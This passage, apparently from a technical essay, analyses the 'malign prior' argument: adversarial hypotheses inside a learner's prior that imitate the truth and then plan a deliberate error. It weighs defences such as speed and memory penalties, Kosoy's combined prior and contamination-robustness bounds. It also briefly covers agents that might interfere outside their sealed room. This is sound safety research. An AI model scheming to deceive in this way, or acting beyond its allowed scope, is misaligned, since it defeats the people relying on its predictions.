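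A difference of only 100 bits in length is enough to produce a ratio of that size. Christiano's example was a model a trillion bits long. That is enough to store about 125,000 books of a megabyte each, and 100 bits is 12 or 13 letters in one of them. For the ratio to be as low as 8, the lengths of the shortest honest and adversarial models would have to be within three bits of each other, out of a trillion. Two descriptions of something that large would hardly ever be so close in length unless one was built from the other.

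Cohen thinks that an adversarial model is built out of an honest one. It has to compute the truth and then decide when and how to deceive, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter than the whole. Cohen's point estimate was therefore that the honest model is simpler, which puts ε/δ below 1. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it, just as a short program that simulates a universe can produce a detailed model of a person. Cohen answered that any reasoning the agents use to compress the data could go into an honest program directly. Christiano sees the question of whether that is possible as the central problem.

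Cohen's fallback, in case the honest model isn't always simpler, was to treat the difference in bits as normally distributed noise. The answer then depends mostly on the standard deviation, which nobody has estimated well. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 50 bits, the chance that ε/δ exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ is about 2 percent. If the standard deviation is 1,000 bits, which is only a billionth of the model's length, the chance is 46 percent.

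Kosoy argued that the ratio is moderate because most biases in a prior raise or lower ε and δ together. For example, a programming language might make worlds built from grids unusually short to describe. This helps agents who evolved in such a world, but they would probably share the bias and target other grid worlds. If our world is one of those, the language shortens the honest program too, and if it isn't, the agents are mostly targeting other worlds. Kosoy allowed one large exception. A simulation hypothesis can need far fewer bits than the honest one to locate the data, and Kosoy proposed changing the prior to remove that advantage. Christiano feared that any prior people write down will have some flaw an attacker can exploit.

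The table converts these positions into ratios. Neither Matolcsi nor Wei Dai, a commenter whom Wyeth quotes, states a ratio, so their rows show the ratios implied by the numbers of simulations they assume. Wei Dai assumes that pointing to a simulated planet takes about as many bits as pointing to the real one, so a trillion simulations together have a trillion times the weight of the real planet.

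| Source | Main assumption | ε/δ |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's breakdown | An honest program can pick out important data directly | 2⁻⁶⁶ |
| Cohen | The honest model is part of the adversarial one | Below 1 |
| Sequence case | Stipulated | 2³ |
| Matolcsi | A million simulated moments for each real one | 2²⁰ |
| Wei Dai, quoted by Wyeth | A trillion simulations, each as heavy as the real world | 2⁴⁰ |
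| Christiano | Small differences in length between very long models | Possibly 2¹⁰⁰ or more |

The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of 2¹⁶⁶, and no experiment supports any of them. Averaging them would be meaningless. A designer who has to pick a value can more usefully ask which guards still work at 2¹⁰⁰ and what drawbacks running them would have.

A large ratio of adversarial to honest prior weight also leaves room for many adversaries. Christiano pointed out that if one adversarial model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, padding it with useless bits yields about 2¹⁰⁰ different adversarial models, none longer than the honest one. They could all err at different times, so a method that removes them one at a time might never finish.

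### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network's prior is implicit in its architecture, random starting values and training method, which together make some functions more likely to result than others. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to this implicit prior. But the byte counts for simulated universes don't carry over, because an ordinary network does too little computation per prediction to simulate a universe from its beginning.

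The limit on running time also affects honest hypotheses. A commenter under Wyeth's post observed that it would usually rule out an exact simulation of our universe, leaving the true hypothesis with a prior weight of zero. δ then has to stand for the best honest approximation within the limit. The commenter expected such a learner to settle on a program that is itself an efficient learner with a better prior, and this inner learner might have goals. The comparison is then between two kinds of fast predictor, and a short description of physics gives neither a clear advantage.

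In the 2021 thread, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that Cohen had avoided the problem by treating a trained network as a perfect Bayesian. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, explained that the Bayesian learner represents the training process, which selects among models. Hubinger accepted this, but still thought most of the danger came from how gradient descent, the usual method of training networks through many small corrections, differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy thought the difference was smaller because she expected any effective learning method to approximate Bayesian learning under some rich prior.

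If Kosoy is right, researchers could estimate the ratio by training many networks from different random starting values and dividing the number of adversarial networks by the number of honest ones. A thousand runs with no adversarial network would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 percent of runs produce one. This assumes that the runs are independent, but Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly. The method also requires a way to recognise an adversarial network before it errs, and comparing predictions cannot do this.

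## Lowering the prior weight of suspect hypotheses

A designer who distrusts certain hypotheses can lower their prior weight and leave the rest of the learner unchanged. This adds little log loss even when the designer penalises the true hypothesis by mistake, but it protects the learner only if the penalty is larger for adversarial hypotheses than for the true one.

### The cost of a penalty in bits

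Suppose the designer divides the weight of every suspect by 2ᵏ, a penalty of k bits, and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The reduced weights sum to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers them, and every hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻ᵏ of its old weight. If ξ is the old mixture and ξ′ is the new one, then for every sequence x

ξ′(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ ξ(x), and so −log₂ ξ′(x) ≤ −log₂ ξ(x) + k.

The guarded learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the unguarded learner's by at most k bits, whichever hypotheses the designer penalised. In the sequence case, wrongly penalising the true hypothesis by 10 bits raises the bound on regret from 20 bits to 30. Over 10,000 rounds, the extra 10 bits average 0.001 bits per round.

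If the same penalty applies to all the adversarial hypotheses but not to the true one, ε/δ drops from 8 to 1/128. Once the data have refuted all other hypotheses, the adversarial ones hold 0.8 percent of the posterior instead of 89 percent, which is too little to outvote the true one. A learner that answers at random with its stated probability would still err 0.8 percent of the time on the round they attack. If that error causes a loss of a million units, the average loss is about 7,800 units, and a 23-bit penalty would reduce it to less than one.

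The possible loss grows in proportion to k, while the adversary's odds shrink by a factor of 2ᵏ. A designer who can recognise the suspect hypotheses can therefore guard against them with very little loss of accuracy. Even if ε/δ were 2¹⁰⁰, a 110-bit penalty would reduce it to about 1/1,000, and mistakenly applying that penalty to the true hypothesis would add at most 0.011 bits of loss per round.

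Other measures of accuracy can suffer more. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use a general bound on a learner's extra errors compared with a predictor that knows the truth:

extra errors ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D),

where L is the informed predictor's expected number of errors and D is at most ln(1/δ). If the informed predictor errs on 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds, the bound is 263 extra errors without the penalty and 330 with a 10-bit penalty on the truth. For a learner that follows only its most probable hypothesis, the general error bound grows like 1/δ, so the same penalty multiplies it by 1,024.

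The learner can also lose all k bits in a single round. Suppose the true hypothesis and one non-adversarial rival have equal weight and first disagree on a critical prediction. A 10-bit penalty on the true hypothesis changes the odds from even to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the rival, so the learner makes a confident error even though no adversary is present.

### When the designer cannot recognise the suspects

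If the truth receives a penalty of k₁ bits and the adversarial hypotheses receive k₂, the new ratio is

log₂(ε′/δ′) = log₂(ε/δ) + k₁ − k₂.

If a test cannot distinguish the true hypothesis from the adversarial ones, it gives both the same k-bit penalty, and the ratio of adversarial to true prior weight stays at 8. The learner may then lose up to k more bits and gains no protection. If the true hypothesis fails the test and the adversarial ones pass, a 10-bit penalty raises the ratio to 8,192.

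A test that catches most adversarial hypotheses can still leave them with a large share of the posterior. If it misses a tenth of the adversarial weight, ε/δ cannot fall below 0.8, however large the penalty. The adversarial hypotheses would still hold 44 percent of the posterior after the data had refuted every other hypothesis except the true one.

A learner cannot identify an adversarial hypothesis from its predictions in time, so the main proposals are to judge hypotheses by their running time, their memory use or how they extract the data from a simulated world.

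### Penalties on running time

A program that simulates a universe before making its first prediction is likely to be slow. A speed prior gives slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, mainly because the universal prior is impossible to compute, and Filan and colleagues introduced a variant:

S(x) = sum, over all programs p that print x, of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to print x).

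Doubling a program's running time lowers its prior weight by one bit, the same as making the program one bit longer. In Schmidhuber's version, length counts twice, so an adversarial program three bits shorter than the honest one has a six-bit advantage before the penalty for running time.

The variant has a loss guarantee if some program can compute the true probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds n). The error bound above still holds, but D now grows in proportion to log n. If the truth is also deterministic, the informed predictor makes no errors and the learner's number of errors grows only like log n. Filan and colleagues proved a similar result for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic sequences, but left open how well it performs on noisy ones.

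For a deterministic truth, the penalty is just the base-2 logarithm of the running time:

| Steps the true program takes to print n symbols | Penalty at n = 10,000 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| n | 13 bits | 0.0013 bits |
| n² | 27 bits | 0.0027 bits |
| n³ | 40 bits | 0.0040 bits |
| 2^(n/10) | 1,000 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 2ⁿ | 10,000 bits | 1 bit |

A physical model that is a million times slower than its rivals on every round receives a total penalty only 20 bits larger than theirs. But if a model's running time doubles with each round, its penalty is as large as the loss from guessing every symbol by flipping a coin. The learner would then have to rely on fast approximations, and its accuracy would depend on how good they are.

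For any given data, all programs that take more than t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. If every adversarial program needed at least 10³⁰ steps, ε would therefore be below about 2⁻⁹⁹, regardless of the programs' lengths. This bound would be ample protection if the truth were a 20-bit program taking n steps, which would have a weight of 2⁻³³, but useless if the truth took a trillion bits to describe.

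The penalty for a one-off start-up period also fades. Suppose the true program takes one step per symbol, and an adversarial program does the same after running for a trillion steps to simulate a universe. The adversarial program's penalty relative to the true one is 27 bits after 10,000 rounds, but only one bit after a trillion. By contrast, Filan and colleagues prove that a program loses all influence in the limit if its running time grows faster than that of some other program that prints the same data.

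An adversarial program can be fast, since it could consist of an efficient honest predictor and a short routine that determines when to err. If that routine doubled the running time, the penalty would be one bit.

The learner also has to compute the prior. Approximating the variant takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time approximation exists. If one did, a fast program could always output the symbol to which the learner gave lower probability, and the learner would mispredict every symbol of a sequence it is guaranteed to predict well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme on the mathematics of agents, describes priors with resource limits as typically computable but still intractable.

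### A penalty on memory

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, penalise storage instead of time. They design an agent that works in a sealed room, maximises its reward for one episode at a time and sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions. They want to exclude models in which the agent's reward depends on what its actions do outside the room, because such models would give the agent a reason to interfere there. These models are not adversarial in the sense of planning an error.

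Their safety result assumes that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. An earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), proves that as the penalty becomes more extreme, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The theorem does not specify how extreme the penalty must be.

The true environment keeps some weight, so the agent still learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. But a penalty that has a negligible effect on log loss may greatly increase how often the agent consults the mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove a bound on the sum of the squared probabilities of consulting the mentor, and this bound is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true environment. A 10-bit penalty on that environment would multiply the bound by 1,024 if nothing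 else in the bound changed.

### Hard limits on length and time

A hard limit amounts to an infinite penalty. *From SLT to AIT*, a post on how neural networks generalise, defines a learner that considers only programs of a fixed length and stops any that exceed a set amount of time or memory. All the programs start with equal weight, but simple predictors still have an advantage because a short program can be padded with meaningless bits to make many different programs of the full length.

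For any program within the limits, the learner's total log loss is at most that program's expected loss plus the length of its shortest description. If the true program is too slow to be permitted, the learner also incurs the extra loss of the best permitted approximation. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 0.9 on every round. An approximation that assigns it 0.89 adds about 8 bits of loss over 10,000 rounds, while a cruder one can add hundreds.

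This loss keeps growing with the length of the sequence, unlike a finite penalty. Filan and colleagues similarly note that a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk, which fixes a polynomial time limit in advance and runs in polynomial time, can fail on sequences that need a slightly higher limit. Their own prior covers every polynomial but takes far longer to compute.

In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the defender of such limits argued that excluding an exact simulation of our universe does little harm, since most science outside particle physics looks for approximations that take less computation. The critic replied that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity, not by the complexity of the approximations they use to apply it. The theory of evolution, for instance, is simple even though working out its consequences is not. The defender has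 the better case for prediction alone, if good approximations exist. The critic was more worried about whether the programs that the limit still allows have goals.

Excluding the truth can make that problem worse, because an adversarial program may then be more accurate than the best honest approximation within the limit. In that case, the ratio of adversarial to honest weight grows as data arrive, rather than staying fixed until the adversary errs. If the honest program assigns probability 0.89 to an outcome and the adversarial one correctly assigns 0.9, the adversary's odds rise by a factor of about 190 over 10,000 rounds, which turns 8 to 1 into about 1,500 to 1.

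### Kosoy's combined prior

Kosoy's proposal, made in the 2021 thread under Michael Cohen's forum post, targets the advantage that simulators have in locating the data. It combines a simplicity prior with a prior that favours easy computation, and it generates each hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is a small positive number (unrelated to the threshold for queries).
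3. Build a random finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and has n possible internal states.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton.

The program represents the laws of physics, which may be simple but slow to compute. The automaton represents the rule for picking the learner's data out of the simulated world. This rule may be complicated but should be fast. A small α makes large automata common. At α = 0.01, about 93 percent of automata have at least 1,000 states. Kosoy's idea is that if the prior already allows every hypothesis a long rule for locating the data, simulators gain little by needing a shorter one.

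This prior does not penalize slow physical models, since the universal prior in the first step ignores running time. Kosoy notes that the result differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor. The total log loss can therefore rise by at most a constant number of bits, though nobody has calculated how many. There is no proof that the prior removes the simulators' advantage. Kosoy hoped for a theorem showing that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar posteriors as α approaches zero.

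Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a loophole in which a very short program runs all possible programs and the locating rule picks out the one the adversary wanted. Kosoy answered that the locating rule also takes bits to specify, because a random automaton with m states contains a particular n-state machine with a probability of only about m⁻ⁿ. If a 100-bit program needed about 100 states, finding them in a 1,000-state automaton would take roughly 1,000 bits, far more than the 100 needed to write the program out directly. This closes the loophole, but the same arithmetic applies to an honest locating rule, so the proposal seems to need many different automata that would all do the honest job.

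### Gaps between the written prior and the right one

Christiano objected more broadly that fixing the locating rule leaves other flaws in the prior. A written prior might use a poor programming language, or ignore what observers can infer from their own existence. Adversaries inside a hypothesis could notice the flaw and reason with a better prior. Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at such reasoning as its adversaries. Kosoy replied with the argument from the previous section that most flaws raise or lower ε and δ together.

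In the formula above, Kosoy expects k₁ and k₂ to be about equal, while Christiano expects adversaries to make k₂ smaller. Kosoy's reply is plausible for a bias toward worlds built from grids, since the inhabitants cannot choose their own physics. It is weaker for a bias toward speed, because an adversary can look for a fast way to imitate our world, while an exact physical model remains slow. Kosoy's answer is to use hypotheses that describe only the parts of reality the learner can model. This would help if honest hypotheses of this kind were as accurate as the adversary's imitation.

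Christiano conceded that a prior only has to be close enough to keep ε/δ manageable, but a 100-bit disadvantage for the truth multiplies that ratio by about 10³⁰ while adding at most 0.01 bits of loss per round in the sequence case. A designer who improved the prior until its predictions were nearly perfect on average could easily miss such a flaw.

### Signs of too heavy a penalty

A tester can look for an excessive penalty by running the guarded and unguarded learners on the same data and plotting the difference in their total log loss. Separate data sets would add too much noise. If each outcome is 1 with probability 0.9, even a perfect predictor's total loss over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of about 95 bits, which would hide a 10-bit penalty.

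With a fixed penalty, the difference may rise at first but never exceeds k bits. The true hypothesis takes longer to recover when its closest competing hypothesis makes similar predictions. If the correct probability is 0.9, it makes up 10 bits in about 190 rounds against a hypothesis that gives 0.8, but needs about 13,000 rounds against one that gives 0.89. In the second case, the learner would favour the wrong hypothesis for the whole sequence but lose less than 8 bits by doing so. With a speed prior, the difference can keep rising at a slowing rate, and with a hard limit that excludes the true hypothesis, it can grow linearly throughout.

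An excessive penalty on running time would do most harm where good predictions need long calculations, and might not affect predictions of simple patterns. With an extreme penalty, the learner would at first favour programs that compute almost nothing, and its predictions would remain little better than chance long after the data had shown a clear pattern. Such poor predictions would be a warning that the penalty was too heavy, but there is no similar warning before an attack when the penalty is too light.

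## Bounding what a contaminated prior can do to a conclusion

A penalty protects a learner only if the designer can tell which hypotheses to penalise. A designer who can't tell can still assume that at most a share ε of the prior is bad, and work out how far a conclusion could move whatever that share contains. This gives a range around each conclusion. It leaves the learner's predictions unchanged, so it reduces accuracy only if the designer acts on the range, for instance by reporting a wider interval or discarding a prediction.

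### The posterior under a contaminated prior

The epsilon-contamination class contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq.

Here π₀ is the prior the designer wrote down, and the contaminant q is any distribution from an allowed set. Before any data arrive, an event with probability p under π₀ can have any probability from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, a range of width ε. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) notes that the class contains every distribution that respects the upper limits for all events, so those limits describe the class completely.

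Data can make the range much wider. Let m(x|π₀) be the probability that the designer's prior gave to the data x, averaged over all parameter values, and let m(x|q) be the probability that the contaminant gave to them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result. Since the prior is a sum of two parts, the posterior is too:

posterior under π = λ(x) × (posterior under π₀) + (1 − λ(x)) × (posterior under q),

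λ(x) = (1 − ε)m(x|π₀) / [(1 − ε)m(x|π₀) + εm(x|q)].

Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019) give this derivation in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*. The weight λ(x) starts at 1 − ε and falls whenever the contaminant predicted the data better than the designer's prior did.

In the estimation case, θ has the prior N(0,1) and the observation X adds noise of variance 1. Suppose the contaminant has prior weight ε = 0.1. The contaminant that fits best puts all its weight on θ = X, which gives the observation a density of 0.399. The designer's prior gives it a density of 0.282 × exp(−X²/4). At X = 0, the posterior weight on the designer's prior is 0.86, close to its initial 0.9. At X = 4 it is 0.10, so the estimate comes mostly from the contaminant.

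### The highest and lowest posterior probabilities

The statistician Peter Huber worked out in 1973 how far an arbitrary contaminant can move the posterior probability of an event A. To push it as low as possible, the contaminant should sit entirely outside A, at the point there with the highest likelihood, where it takes the most weight away from A. To push the probability as high as possible, it should sit at the likeliest point inside A. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, state the result as

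lowest P(A|x) = P₀(A|x) / (1 + ε\*r(Aᶜ)),

highest P(A|x) = (P₀(A|x) + ε\*r(A)) / (1 + ε\*r(A)).

P₀(A|x) is the original posterior probability of A, Aᶜ is everything outside A, and ε\* is ε/(1 − ε). The term r(A) is the highest likelihood of any parameter value in A, divided by m(x|π₀).

The table applies these formulas to the estimation case. It also gives the range of the estimate itself, which is the posterior mean.

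| Observation X | Original estimate | Weight on the original analysis, with q at X | Range of the estimate | Range of probability for the original 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.09 to 0.09 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 to 1.43 | 0.68 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.42 to 2.70 | 0.38 to 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.86 to 4.60 | 0.10 to 0.99 |

The highest estimate at X = 4 comes from a contaminant at about 5.35. A contaminant further out would raise the estimate more for the same posterior weight, but it would fit the observation too poorly to keep much weight.

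Under the stated prior, the probability of an observation 4 or more from zero is only 0.5 percent. Al-Labadi and Evans call this situation prior-data conflict, meaning that the true value seems to lie in the tails of the prior. They show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict but may not be when there is. A wide range is therefore a useful warning, since in this case it appears when the designer's prior has clearly predicted badly.

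*Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 1997) uses the fact that the extreme posteriors come from the corners of the set of priors. Each corner of a contamination class puts all of ε on one hypothesis, so finding the bounds for a finite list of N hypotheses requires N ordinary Bayesian calculations. In the three-hypothesis example from the background section, suppose that Steady and Coin keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.4 and the remaining 0.1 can go anywhere. After the ten days, the probability of a 1 on day 11 ranges from 0.76, if the 0.1 goes to Turncoat, to 0.89, if it goes to Steady or Coin.

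### A contaminant that imitates the truth

In the sequence case, the event of interest is that the true hypothesis is true. Suppose again that the data have refuted all the ordinary hypotheses, and that a contaminant with weight ε = 2⁻¹⁷ has predicted exactly as the truth has. The original posterior probability of the truth is then 1, and Huber's formula reduces to

lowest posterior weight of the truth = 1 / (1 + ε/δ) = 1/9.

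This is the same 1/9 weight that the true hypothesis had in the unguarded mixture, and more data do not raise it until the contaminant's predictions differ from those of the true hypothesis.

In the estimation case, by contrast, a small λ is harmless because a contaminant has to agree with the data about θ to fit them. After 10,000 observations with an average of 0, a contaminant placed at 0 would leave a weight of only 0.08 on the original analysis. But by then both analyses put θ very close to 0, and no contaminant can move the estimate by more than about 0.012. A small λ is dangerous in the sequence case because two hypotheses can agree on every past round and still give opposite predictions for the next one.

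The figure of 1/9 also depends on the contaminant fitting the data no better than the truth does. If the truth predicts every symbol with certainty, nothing can fit better. But if the truth assigns a probability of 0.9 to a 1 on every round, then over 10,000 rounds it would typically assign the observed sequence a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹⁰. An arbitrary contaminant could predict that exact sequence with certainty, which would reduce the truth's lowest posterior weight to practically zero.

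We can construct that contaminant only by choosing q after seeing the data. Adversarial hypotheses are in the prior before the data arrive, so they can fit the noise only by luck. For any q fixed in advance, a standard inequality shows that the probability of its likelihood ever exceeding 100 times the truth's is at most 1 percent. So with at least 99 percent probability, the truth's weight never falls below 1/801 once the data have ruled out the ordinary hypotheses. This bound is much weaker than 1/9, but it holds at every round.

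### Which contaminants to allow

*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) considers three sets of contaminants: all distributions, all symmetric single-peaked distributions, and all distributions that keep the whole prior π single-peaked. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) works out ranges for contaminants that are themselves single-peaked, with and without symmetry.

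Restrictions of this kind can greatly narrow the range. *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993) uses the prior N(0,2), noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, and requires the contaminated prior to keep its single peak at 0. The worst contaminant then has to fill in parts of the prior's slopes until they are flat, rather than put all its mass at a single point. The second column below applies Huber's formula to the same intervals.

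| Observation | Range for the 95% interval, any contaminant | Range if the prior keeps its single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.55 to 0.97 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

In another of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test. The prior for true ability has mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and the test's error has standard deviation 10. If the prior must keep its peak and median at 100, the probability that the child's ability is above 100 lies between 0.89 and 0.91. Allowing arbitrary contaminants would widen this range to about 0.82 to 0.92.

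The narrower ranges are justified only if the restriction is true. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, distinguishes a class of reasonable priors, each of which someone might hold, from a reasonable class of priors, whose members need not be plausible individually. Assuming a single peak is reasonable when a designer may have drawn a bell curve slightly wrong, but it gives no protection against an adversary, who would choose the spike. In the sequence case, it isn't clear what a single peak would mean, because programs have no natural order.

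Berger and Berliner spend more of their paper on another use of the class: choosing the prior in it that gives the observed data the highest probability, then analysing the data with that prior. When q can be anything, this method places the contaminant at θ = X, so in the estimation case the estimate is 0 at X = 0 and 3.79 at X = 4. The method gives the data more weight as their conflict with the original prior grows, and ends up relying on the data.

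 In practice, the estimate stays near X/2 for ordinary observations and approaches X for extreme ones.

If the stated prior is right, this guard moderately raises the average squared error, from 0.50 to about 0.61, whereas reporting X itself would raise it to 1. If θ is really 5, the guard lowers the risk from 6.5 to about 1.3. Choosing the estimate that is best under the worst prior in the class, or capping the risk directly, would give different guards. The method doesn't help in the sequence case. An adversarial hypothesis that has matched a deterministic truth on every round fits exactly as well as the truth, so the best-fitting prior is as likely to give the extra weight to the adversarial hypothesis as to the truth.

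Al-Labadi and colleagues also study geometric contamination, which multiplies the two distributions instead of adding them:

π is proportional to π₀^(1−ε) × q^ε.

Under geometric contamination, a hypothesis with no weight in π₀ also has no weight in π, so this class cannot represent an adversary that the designer left out. The contaminant q also keeps its exponent of ε however badly it predicts, whereas under ordinary contamination a poorly fitting contaminant loses weight as data arrive.

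Their coin example, in which the coin lands heads 11 times in 20 tosses, shows the difference. Sensitivity here is how fast the posterior moves away from the original one as ε increases from zero. With a stated prior centred on a 25 percent chance of heads and a contaminant concentrated more tightly around the same value, the sensitivity is 0.33 for ordinary contamination and 3.01 for geometric. With a uniform stated prior and a contaminant centred on 50 percent, which agrees with the data, it is 0.21 for ordinary contamination and 0.10 for geometric.

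### Robustness against precision

A statement can be robust because it rules out very little. For example, the claim that θ is some real number has probability 1 under every prior in the class. De la Horra and Fernandez called this a trade-off between robustness and precision in the title of a 1994 paper.

Al-Labadi and Evans generalise a result from that paper. They rank the values of θ by how much the data raised belief in each, and build an interval from the top of the ranking down. If the interval's original posterior probability is at least one half, its probability under contamination varies over the narrowest range of any set with the same original posterior probability.

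For X = 4, the shortest 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 3.39, and contamination can reduce its probability to 0.10. The interval built from the ranking is 2.3 times as long, running from 0.84 to 7.16, but its probability cannot fall below 0.90. For X = 0, the two intervals are identical, so the designer gives up precision only when the observation conflicts with the prior.

### The dispute over Bayesian brittleness

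Some statisticians have argued that ranges like these can be as wide as possible no matter how much data a learner has. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) begins with an example where this doesn't happen. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is 0.91. Miscounting the coins slightly, or assuming that slightly unbalanced coins are fair, hardly changes this probability.

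Owhadi and colleagues then consider a learner that must use samples to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. The designer specifies beliefs about the distribution's first k moments (its mean, its mean square and so on) and allows every prior consistent with them. They prove that, for any k and any number of samples, the estimates under these priors range from 0 to 1 if the instruments record the data finely enough.

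In one of their examples, the learner sees a single data point at 0.5, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 controls whether the distribution leans low or high. Under the original model, the estimate of θ is 0.5. The altered model is almost identical, but for every θ below 0.999 it cuts the density in a tiny interval around 0.5 by a factor of a billion. Seeing 0.5 is then overwhelming evidence that θ is at least 0.999, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

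One defence is to forbid models that make the observed data so improbable. Owhadi and colleagues test this by requiring every model to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. In their example, the quantity of interest has an upper bound of 0.5 before the learner sees any data. With α = 1 the bound stays at 0.5, but the learner learns nothing because every model gives the data the same probability. With α = 2 the bound rises to 0.8, and with α = 10 to 0.99. Mendoza and Gutierrez Pena (2010) similarly note that a procedure that gives the same result for very different distributions counts as robust, though "completely insensitive" might describe it better.

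Critics objected that nobody would hold the priors that make Bayesian inference brittle. Owhadi and Scovel (2015) restated their results in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a guest post on a statistics blog, and added a result about priors that put almost no weight near the truth. The statistician Christian Hennig commented that a Bayesian can simply avoid such priors "because they look silly". Owhadi and Scovel agreed for cases where the parameter space is bounded and contains the truth, since a prior that puts some weight everywhere is then robust in their sense. They maintained that the problem remains when the parameter space is unbounded or the model is wrong. When another commenter suggested dividing the outcomes into coarse bins, Owhadi and Scovel accepted that this would restore robustness but said it would make the learner less able to converge on the truth.

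Hennig's answer works for a designer choosing a prior, but it doesn't solve the problem of adversarial hypotheses, which the designer did not choose and cannot inspect. Critics object that the worst priors found by Owhadi and colleagues depend on the data, but they can fairly reply that worst priors always do in this kind of analysis. Huber's formula, for example, puts the contaminant wherever the observed likelihood is highest. The dependence still matters for a learner facing adversarial hypotheses, because a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive can have its gap in the right place only by luck or by predicting the data.

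Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a bound that accounts for both the stability and the brittleness. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For fixed data,

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where Z is the average likelihood under the original prior, scaled so that the highest possible likelihood is 1. A small enough change to the prior therefore has a small effect. But Z shrinks as the data become more informative or more surprising, and the guarantee shrinks with it. In the estimation case with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.28 at X = 0, where a contaminant at X actually moves the posterior by 0.14. At X = 4 the bound is about 15, which says nothing, since the distance cannot exceed 1.

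Sprungk points out that a prior within a small distance of the original can put no weight near the truth, and then no amount of data will restore it. This can't happen in the epsilon-contamination class, because every prior in it keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the stated weight on every hypothesis. At worst, contamination adds competing hypotheses, as in the sequence case.

### Contaminated priors and contaminated data

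Huber is better known for applying the same formula to data, where each observation comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. *Posterior Robustness with Milder Conditions* (2023) studies this kind of problem in regression, where some observations are extreme outliers. If the data are contaminated with ε = 0.1, about ten of 100 observations will be bad, and collecting more data will bring more bad ones. If the prior is contaminated instead, all 100 observations are sound, but there is a 10 percent chance that θ itself came from an unexpected source.

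The two models can move the estimate in opposite directions. Suppose that X is 4 and the original estimate is 2. Contaminating the prior at X raises the estimate to 3.8, because the surprising reading is treated as evidence that θ is unusual. If instead one reading in ten has a noise variance of 100, the estimate falls to about 1.1, because the reading itself is treated as suspect. A single observation is not enough to tell which model is right. Several more readings near 4 would suggest that θ is unusual, while several near 0 would suggest that the first reading was faulty.

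## Choosing the prediction that is best under the worst prior in a set

A learner that knows only a range for a probability still has to make a prediction. One way to choose is to find each possible prediction's highest expected loss under any prior in the set, and then make the prediction for which this worst case is lowest. If Γ is the set of distributions the designer allows, the learner chooses the action a that minimises

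max E_P[L(a)], taken over all distributions P in Γ.

Statisticians call this rule Gamma-minimax, after the Greek letter that denotes the set of priors. Economists usually state it in terms of gains and call it maxmin expected utility. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) describe it as perhaps the best-studied way to decide with a set of probabilities. They cite Abraham Wald's 1950 work and a 1989 paper in which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. The most distinctive axiom is that someone who likes two gambles equally will like a hedge between them at least as much as either one.

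The rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian prediction if the set contains a single prior, and the learner ignores its prior altogether if the set contains every distribution. The accuracy cost therefore depends mainly on the size of the set the designer allows.

### The most uncertain distribution in the set

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that under log loss, the prediction that does best in the worst case is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy. A distribution's entropy is the expected log loss of a learner that knows the distribution is right, so entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. The result requires the set to be closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every average of its members.

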